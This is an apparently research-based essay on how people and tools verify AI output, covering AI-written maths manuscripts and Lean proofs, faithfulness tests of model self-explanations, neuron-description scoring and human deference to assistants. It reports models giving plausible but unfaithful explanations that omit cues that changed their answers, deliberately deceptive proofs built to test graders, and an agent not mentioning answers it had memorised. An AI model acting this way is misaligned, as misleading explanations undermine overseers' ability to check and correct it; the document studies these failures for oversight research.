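These scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*. In 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten research problems. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of an earlier model, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow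 can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

The figure for human accuracy is less out of date, because human readers have not improved nearly as fast. But it probably overstates how well they would do now, since a new research result is harder to judge than a competition problem with a known solution.

Models can also write flawed proofs designed to pass as correct. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses repeated self-criticism to produce deceptive proofs in large numbers. The researchers intended it for testing AI graders, but the same process could remove the clumsy errors that human readers notice first. They also assembled a set of expert-graded olympiad solutions and describe expert inspection as costly to scale.

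### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

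The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. It is unclear whether a person or a model found the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected theorems. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers, and that more errors would probably turn up.

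About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. By itself, this is very weak evidence that the code helped, because the three withdrawals came from a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. A better reason to trust the code is that a sign error serious enough to break an argument would normally stop a formal version from passing Lean's check.

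However, a theorem with Lean code has not necessarily been checked. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code always covered the main result. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, although Xena gives no reason to expect mismatches.

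That leaves about 400 manuscripts with no code, and some of the others have code for only part of the argument. If careful reading took a week per manuscript, one specialist would need about 15 years to read all 722. Specialists could share the work, but only a few people may know enough to judge a given result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) uses the term "trust bottleneck" for the problem that no researcher can personally verify every result. The bottleneck existed before AI, but writing a paper used to take far longer than checking it.

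A model that rarely writes convincing but invalid proofs can still produce many of them when it tries thousands of problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If such a model truly solved 340 of them and wrote a convincing but invalid proof for 1% of the rest, about 37 of its 377 apparent solutions, or nearly 10%, would be invalid. The true error rate of OpenAI's release may be much lower.

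If 10% of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code were wrong, readers with the accuracy reported for the *Open Proof Corpus* would catch about 36 of the 40 wrong ones. They would also reject about 35 of the 360 correct ones, so nearly half of their objections would be mistaken. Checking the objections would take more expert time.

Machine checking handles this volume better. According to Hales, people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Running the check can still take a lot of computing power. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Claude's 13 million lines, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

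### Correct proofs that readers cannot follow

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes the written proof of the Navier–Stokes result as mostly incomprehensible, but thanks to the Lean version there seems to be little doubt that it is correct. A reader who judged the proof by its clarity would have wrongly rejected it, which is the opposite mistake to accepting a persuasive wrong explanation.

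The same seven specialists found most of the write-ups in OpenAI's October release "impenetrable". They also report that many of the written proofs differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways. A Lean check covers only the formal proof, so it can't catch errors in the written one. For example, someone could publish the faulty proof about the square root of 12 alongside valid Lean code that proves the same theorem another way. The theorem would be proved, but anyone who relied on the written proof would still learn the mistake in step 3.

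Friedman argues that accepting a theorem only because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority, and that mathematicians don't know a result is true until they have studied it and convinced themselves. This is a good argument about understanding but a much weaker one about reliability, because a persuasive wrong proof can convince a reader, whereas Lean would reject it.

Authors can get some of the benefits of both expert reading and machine checking by formalising their own work. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses AI and Lean to verify research papers and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model. Authors know what they meant to prove, so they are well placed to notice when the formal statement differs from it. They can also rewrite the published argument wherever the formal version exposes a gap.

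## Explanations of the model's own workings: why sounding right is not enough

Unlike a mathematical proof, a model's account of how it reached an answer doesn't contain everything an expert needs to judge whether it's correct. If a chatbot writes "I ruled out an infection because the patient has no fever", a doctor can check the medicine but can't tell whether the missing fever influenced the answer. A lawyer has the same problem with a model's reasons for preferring one precedent to another.

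### Plausible, true and unfaithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes describes how the program works. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it could affect a legal decision.

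An explanation can be factually correct and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that bacon is pork and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A chef from Casablanca might accept all of this. But when the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, GPT-4 answered no. If it had based its first answer on the scarcity of pork, it should have answered yes again.

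This shows that the explanation was a bad guide to how GPT-4 handles such questions. It doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful, because GPT-4 could have used reasoning about pork for one question and not for the other.

Reading alone can't confirm that a model's explanation is faithful, though it can sometimes show that the explanation is incomplete, for instance when the stated reasons point to a different answer from the one the model gave. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. That is slightly too strong, because readers can sometimes spot an incomplete explanation.

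An explanation can help users make better decisions without describing how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because highlighted words would signal a right answer, but the highlights would not describe how the system works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

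To test faithfulness, researchers have to compare the explanation with what the model does.

### Predicting the model's other answers

One test is counterfactual simulatability. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A reader then uses the explanation to predict how the model will answer related questions, called counterfactuals. Finally, the researchers put those questions to the model and compare its answers with the predictions. Chen and colleagues score an explanation by its precision:

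precision = correct predictions / related questions to which the explanation implies an answer

If an explanation implies answers to five related questions and the model gives four of those answers, precision is 80%. The pork belly question counts as a miss.

Chen and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, and their readers were crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. To check that the measure could detect a bad explanation, the researchers forced a model to argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They also expected reasoning written before an answer to be more revealing than reasons written afterwards, but found no clear difference.

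People also rated how plausible each explanation was, judging its facts and logic. These ratings were almost unrelated to precision, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model. The correlation was about 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The raters did agree to some extent on which explanations were plausible, since their scores correlated with one another at about 0.38.

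Some of this may be noise. Chen and colleagues generated ten related questions for each explanation, and the explanations implied answers to only about six of them. A precision score based on so few questions is rough, which makes any real correlation look weaker, but a strong one would probably still have been visible.

### Self-explanations that do help

Precision also leaves out how well a reader could have predicted the model without the explanation. Someone who knows that a model answered yes to one question might simply guess yes for the next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured predictions both with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

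gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In a typical pair, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease, then decides again for a patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. If changing the age changes the answer, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. Five other language models made the predictions.

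Explanations from all 18 models helped. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning traces in place of the explanations written for users. (Whether traces help users catch wrong answers is a separate question, as the experiment with exam problems showed.)

These results are good evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer, then measured the gain again for the leading models in each family.

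| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack. But the other model's explanations still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Perhaps models weigh factors such as age or cholesterol in similar ways, so an explanation that is faithful to one is roughly faithful to another. Or perhaps any sensible explanation helps by pointing out which details matter. In either case, most of the benefit doesn't require a model to report on its own workings.

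Some explanations were also much worse than average. For between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men. It didn't follow its stated principle, though a moral philosopher might find that principle perfectly respectable. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

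Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes. But the models don't seem to have been systematically hiding social bias. When they predicted a person's income, for example, their misleading explanations had more to do with education and occupation than with race or sex.

Random variation explains some of the remaining errors, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues repeated questions to measure this variation and estimated that a perfect predictor would have achieved a gain of 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model. The actual gains were about 35%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

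### When people make the predictions

People may benefit much less from these explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that rise may have come from seeing each question a second time.

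The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. They did well when GPT-4 had stated a rule that also covered the new question. They had more trouble when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

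Hong and Roth also had language models make the same kind of prediction. Explanations improved the models' accuracy much more than the volunteers', by around 15 points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. On the questions that both answered, a language model's prediction matched the volunteer's only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. So the gains that Mayne and colleagues found may not carry over to human readers. Neither study tested whether subject experts do better than other people.

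### Planted cues

In a hint test, researchers add a hint to a question so that they know in advance of one possible reason for the model's answer. Suppose a model answers B to a medical question. The researchers ask again, adding a note that a senior doctor favours C, and the model switches to C. If its explanation discusses only the patient's symptoms, it leaves out the note that changed the answer.

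Scoring the explanation requires no medical knowledge, because the scorer only has to check whether it mentions the note. Medical knowledge could even mislead the scorer. If C happens to be correct, the explanation may be medically sound, and a doctor would have no reason to object.

The usual score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention using the cue. In an invented example, a note changes 200 answers and 80 of the explanations mention using it, so the score is 40%. Mayne and colleagues trace this approach to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language models don't always say what they think*. A 2025 paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied it to newer models. Both found that explanations can leave out what influenced the answer.

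Some answers would have changed even without the cue. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked an identical question, so a single run isn't definitive evidence. Researchers need to repeat each question to find out how often the answer changes without the cue. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, in which case the model isn't behaving quite as it does in normal use.

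A more serious problem is that the note changes fewer of the answers given by newer models. If it changes only 5 answers out of 1,000, researchers have just 5 explanations to check, and those may be unusual. Mayne and colleagues call this a "vanishing signal" and make the same criticism of tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which states that the company had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

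Passing a hint test is also limited evidence. A model that mentions a planted note has reported one influence, which the researchers chose because it was easy to recognise. Its explanation could still leave out subtler influences that nobody planted.

### Descriptions of single neurons

Some explanations describe a part of a model, such as a neuron, instead of a whole answer. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model reads. A neuron that activates strongly on "1959" and "2003" might get the description "years". Researchers write similar descriptions for features, which are patterns of activity that often involve many neurons.

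Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this work. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) outlines their method. They showed GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and asked it for a short description. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each piece of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations, p, and the real ones, a:

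r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here p̄ and ā are the averages, and Σ means the sum over all the pieces of text. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The faulty description comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), but the activations below are invented.

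| Text contains | Number of texts | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2000" | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| "2001" | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |

On all 15 texts, r is 0.5. Without the five "2001" texts, r is 1, a perfect score for a description that is half wrong. In practice, a test can easily miss such texts. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions on five passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%.

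OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, states that GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 (about 1,700, according to Huang and colleagues), but the vast majority scored poorly. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's but far from perfect.

Huang and colleagues then checked 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They looked for texts that fit the description but might not activate the neuron, and for texts that activated the neuron without fitting the description. They measured precision, the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of texts activating the neuron that fit the description. In the example above, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1.

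The 300 descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these descriptions, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a more accurate description.

Even an accurate description of a neuron might not explain what the neuron does for the model. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 tasks such as naming the year after a given year. They then replaced a "years" neuron's activation with its value from a different input. If the model used the neuron to track the year, its answer should have changed accordingly. They found little or no such effect for the neurons they tested.

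*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that people tended to prefer descriptions with higher original scores. But this may only mean that people and the scoring method overlooked the same errors. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that most human evaluations ask whether a description matches the texts that activate a neuron most, which measures only recall for the strongest activations. A rater who saw five passages containing "2000" would have no reason to object to the description "the years 2000 and 2001".

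More recent methods train models to describe internal activity directly. Mayne and colleagues cite several such projects, including a 2026 paper on "activation oracles". Their descriptions are ordinary prose, so they can be as plausible and as wrong as a neuron description, and must be checked against real activations in the same way.

### A coherent rule that was wrong

Many recent language models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which the "experts" are sub-networks and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of text. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash describe hundreds of these sub-networks. For each one, Gemini read 20 excerpts that had strongly activated the sub-network and wrote a one-sentence rule. A separate run of Gemini then used the rule to sort 20 new excerpts, 10 that had activated that sub-network and 10 that had activated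 others.

Most rules did well. They scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One rule that failed was for a sub-network in a Qwen model. The excerpts included Murphy's law and a remark by Socrates about seeking what you don't know. Gemini's rule was that the sub-network responds to connecting words in "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions and laws". It actually responds to explanations and causal reasoning on any subject, including business and everyday life. The rule picked out only 2 of the 10 new excerpts that it should have, and its F1 was 0.30.

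The rule was coherent and partly right, and the famous examples made it look well supported. Someone who knew philosophy would have recognised Socrates and had no reason to suspect the subject was irrelevant. The mistake became obvious only when Gemini applied the rule to new excerpts.

According to another rule, a sub-network predicts verbs of achievement and overcoming. The excerpts included a few of these, such as "defeat" and "prevail", but most of the relevant verbs were ordinary, such as "pull" and "call". On new excerpts, the rule matched 1 of the 10 it should have and none it shouldn't have. Precision was therefore 1.0 and recall 0.1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1.0 × 0.1 / 1.1, or 0.18.

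The other rules' high scores also call for caution. Herbst and colleagues took both the original and the new excerpts from the 40 that activated each sub-network most strongly. A rule could score well on those excerpts and still fail to describe what the sub-network does on other text.

Nobody tested whether people would have believed the faulty rules. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines a language model's accounts of another AI system. Its central assumption is that a well-formed but wrong account misleads the reader, but it acknowledges that it also had no human participants to test this. The assumption is reasonable given how doctors and lay people respond to wrong advice, but there is little direct evidence that it holds for explanations of this kind.

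### Interpretability researchers as judges

Researchers who study the internal workings of models are the closest we have to experts on this subject. They have an advantage over doctors and lawyers because they can run experiments on the model, but their published explanations are an imperfect standard for judging other explanations.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that designs its own experiments to work out what parts of a model do. One task was to explain how a small model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, described the parts involved, mostly attention heads, which move information between words. GPT-5 compared these descriptions with those that human researchers had published for six tasks. The agent's results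 were fairly close to the published ones.

However, some of the disagreements may have been the human researchers' mistakes. They had described one attention head as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The published label may fit the sentences the original researchers studied, but it is a poor general description. An agent that copied the label would have scored better than one that noticed the problem.

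Agreement can also be misleading. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John task without giving it experimental results, it listed the published attention heads and what they do. It had evidently learned the answer in training, although it never mentioned this during its analysis. The agent did also use its experimental results, because its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of them with noise. But a judge who saw only the final explanation could not have told how much of it came from the experiments.

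Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't depend on human explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output. They used such swaps on five of the six tasks to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, from −1 to 1. Human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18, so the human researchers had found some real structure. The agent's average score was below the human score on all five tasks, though its best attempt beat the human grouping on three.

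On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored well on the swap test also tended to agree with the human groupings, but on the fifth, score and agreement were almost unrelated. The test checks only whether the heads in a group are interchangeable, so a group could score well even if its description were wrong.

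## What judges do when they know the model is usually right

People who know that a model is usually right have a reason to accept its answer whatever they think of its explanation. Such deference is often sensible for someone who just needs an answer, but it is useless for checking the model, because a person who always defers only repeats the model's answer.

### "Answer if I know, otherwise defer"

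Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses on the other 60, for an expected score of 70. A model gets 28 of those 40 and 42 of the other 60 right, so it also scores 70. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model's answers to the rest, they score 40 + 42 = 82.

Together, the person and the model scored 12 points higher than either did alone. On the 60 unfamiliar questions, the person accepted every answer the model gave, including all 18 wrong ones. The hit rate and false-positive rate were both 100%, so the person did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The entire 12-point gain came from questions the person could have answered without reading the model's explanations.

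If the person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share a of every kind of question, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)a

gain over the model alone = k(1 − a)

The gain shrinks as the model improves. It can become a loss if the person is sometimes wrong on questions they think they know the answer to.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy with the strategy (k = 40%) | Gain over the model | Gain if the person is right on only 95% of "known" questions |
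|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 12 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points | 2 points |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 points | −1.2 points |

The gain is also smaller if the model's errors fall mainly on questions that the person can't answer either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with lay participants on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right and the participants' majority vote got 49.9%. The majority was right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using confidence ratings to choose between the two answers raised accuracy by just 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

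It can work better to give people only the questions the AI is least sure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI system judged 87.7% correctly. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it judged 60.5% correctly and the workers 71.3%, so using the workers' verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This approach depends on the system being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In the deception tests that Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not predict its mistakes.

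A high joint score is therefore poor evidence of oversight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly argues that people can do well by complying with an accurate system, but that appropriate reliance means telling its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

### A second look at an encouraging result

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that non-experts can get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. Participants answered 100 factual questions from MMLU or 100 questions from QuALITY, a test about short stories. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. They could ask a language model anything and restart the conversation.

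| | Factual questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

These figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each task who had done better than the model when working alone, because the experiment was meant to study people who needed the model's help.

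Participants thought cross-examination helped. For example, some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. People who restarted the conversation were also less likely to be right. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but on the reading questions, conversation length made no clear difference in either dataset.

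Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain on factual questions came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring when they didn't. This would have been less useful for the stories, which people didn't have time to read in full.

The strategy could account for the whole gain. The factual questions had four options, so someone who scores 57% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest knows about 43% of them. Copying a model that is right on 57% of the rest would raise the score to about 76%, almost exactly what people achieved. However, the same calculation gives between 72% and 77% for the reading questions, depending on how people prompt the model, which is also close to the actual result. A good match therefore doesn't show that people used the strategy.

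The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. Cross-examination could have helped them with hard questions even if they still got more of those wrong than easy ones. The reanalysis shows that the original result has a simpler explanation than skilled questioning, but it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

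### Questions that people could not answer alone

To rule out the simple strategy, Recchia and colleagues needed questions whose answers participants would rarely know, so they used two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban grammar. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5. Participants could not use any other source. The researchers gave them the questioning techniques that participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had recommended.

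When asked directly, GPT-3.5 correctly answered three of each person's four questions (75%). People were right 55% of the time on their own. After talking to GPT-3.5, they were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than GPT-3.5 alone. A second group, who first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both options, was right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from GPT-3.5's score.

The figures in the extended version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*) show where the loss came from. People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 occasions when GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong. But they missed about 100 of the 576 questions that GPT-3.5 had right, so they would have scored higher by copying its answer every time.

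In 40 of the 72 successes, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, GPT-3.5 itself switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions may stop working with newer models, which could contradict themselves less when they are wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The main study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who worked through 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. They earned $17.50 per question. A few reported professional experience or training in medicine or law, but most had none.

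For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and revised their probabilities. The instructions warned them that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong. In fact, 36 of its 48 answers were correct. Participants then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet, without using chatbots, and gave their final probabilities.

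Half of the participants also received six suggestions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The suggestions for it included looking up the two verbs that differed between the options.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| Participants with research suggestions | 73% |
| Participants without research suggestions | 74% |
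| Separate group of ten who saw no AI answers | 73% |

The difference between the two main groups could be due to chance. In the first wave of 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave of 39, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, there was no clear difference. The suggestions were mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

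The ten people who saw no AI answers did about as well on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in the group of ten, but only 4 points, or about two questions, among those who saw the answers without suggestions. Scores would cluster like this if most people adopted most of GPT-4's answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the group of ten was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

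### When finding nothing counts as support

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true in the second wave, where participants had money at stake. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The participants' notes show how this bias could work. One person who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. Another could not understand the legal question well enough to decide, and leaned towards GPT-4 because it was usually correct. A third checked whether the research results agreed with GPT-4's answer,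 and they did.

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to expose a wrong answer. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a search would expose 10 of the 25 wrong ones without ever casting doubt on a right one. That leaves 90 answers with no contradiction, of which 75 are right. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence only slightly, from 75% to 83%.

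In this example, confidence in some wrong answers rises even though the person has reasoned perfectly. But average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 50%, because it drops to zero for the 10 that the search exposes and rises to 83% for the other 15. In the study, average confidence in wrong answers went up, so participants were probably giving too much weight to a search that found nothing or to facts that fitted GPT-4's answer.

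The way they searched may have made this worse. In the first wave, people who finished early were told to spend the remaining time verifying specific claims in GPT-4's answer. Many sentences in a wrong answer can be acceptable, as the surgical arguments in *FindTheFlaws* showed, so someone who checks them one by one may keep finding support without testing the step that fails.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 learned largely from text on the internet, so a quick internet search may also support its mistakes. Also, only 12 answers were wrong, so a few with misleading search results could have raised the average.

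Recording an initial opinion, which some researchers recommend for doctors who use AI, did not prevent the problem. On average, participants initially assigned the correct option a probability only slightly above 50%, so most had little reason to stick to their first view.

### Whether experts would defer less

Recchia and colleagues warn that the strong bias they observed may not carry over to settings where judging is easier, such as when the judges are experts. This limit is real because experts know more of the answers, so they need to defer less often, and they know better what a contradiction would look like and where to find it.

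In a small comparison within the study, people with a medical or legal background did no better overall than the others. But the comparison covered all 48 questions, including ones on contract law and Lojban, where a medical student has no advantage, so it could easily have missed a benefit in people's own fields.

Results from other studies are mixed. The clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's medical answers often sided with it when its answer differed from the answer key. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, experts working with an AI system did no better than the system alone. Novices trusted the system more than the experts did and followed more of its wrong advice, which suggests that expertise gave some protection.

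The results are more encouraging in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against people who fail to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers with AI help caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either unaided reviewers or the AI alone. They were checking a case against specific legal requirements, which may be easier than judging an argument about an unfamiliar subject.

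### How an assistant's track record affects trust

Deference would be less of a problem if people quickly noticed when an assistant was unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether they do. The participants were psychology students in the first three and US adults recruited online in the fourth.

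Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

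Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants ended up choosing the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | After four right answers | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
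| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

(Experiment 3 also had groups who received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.)

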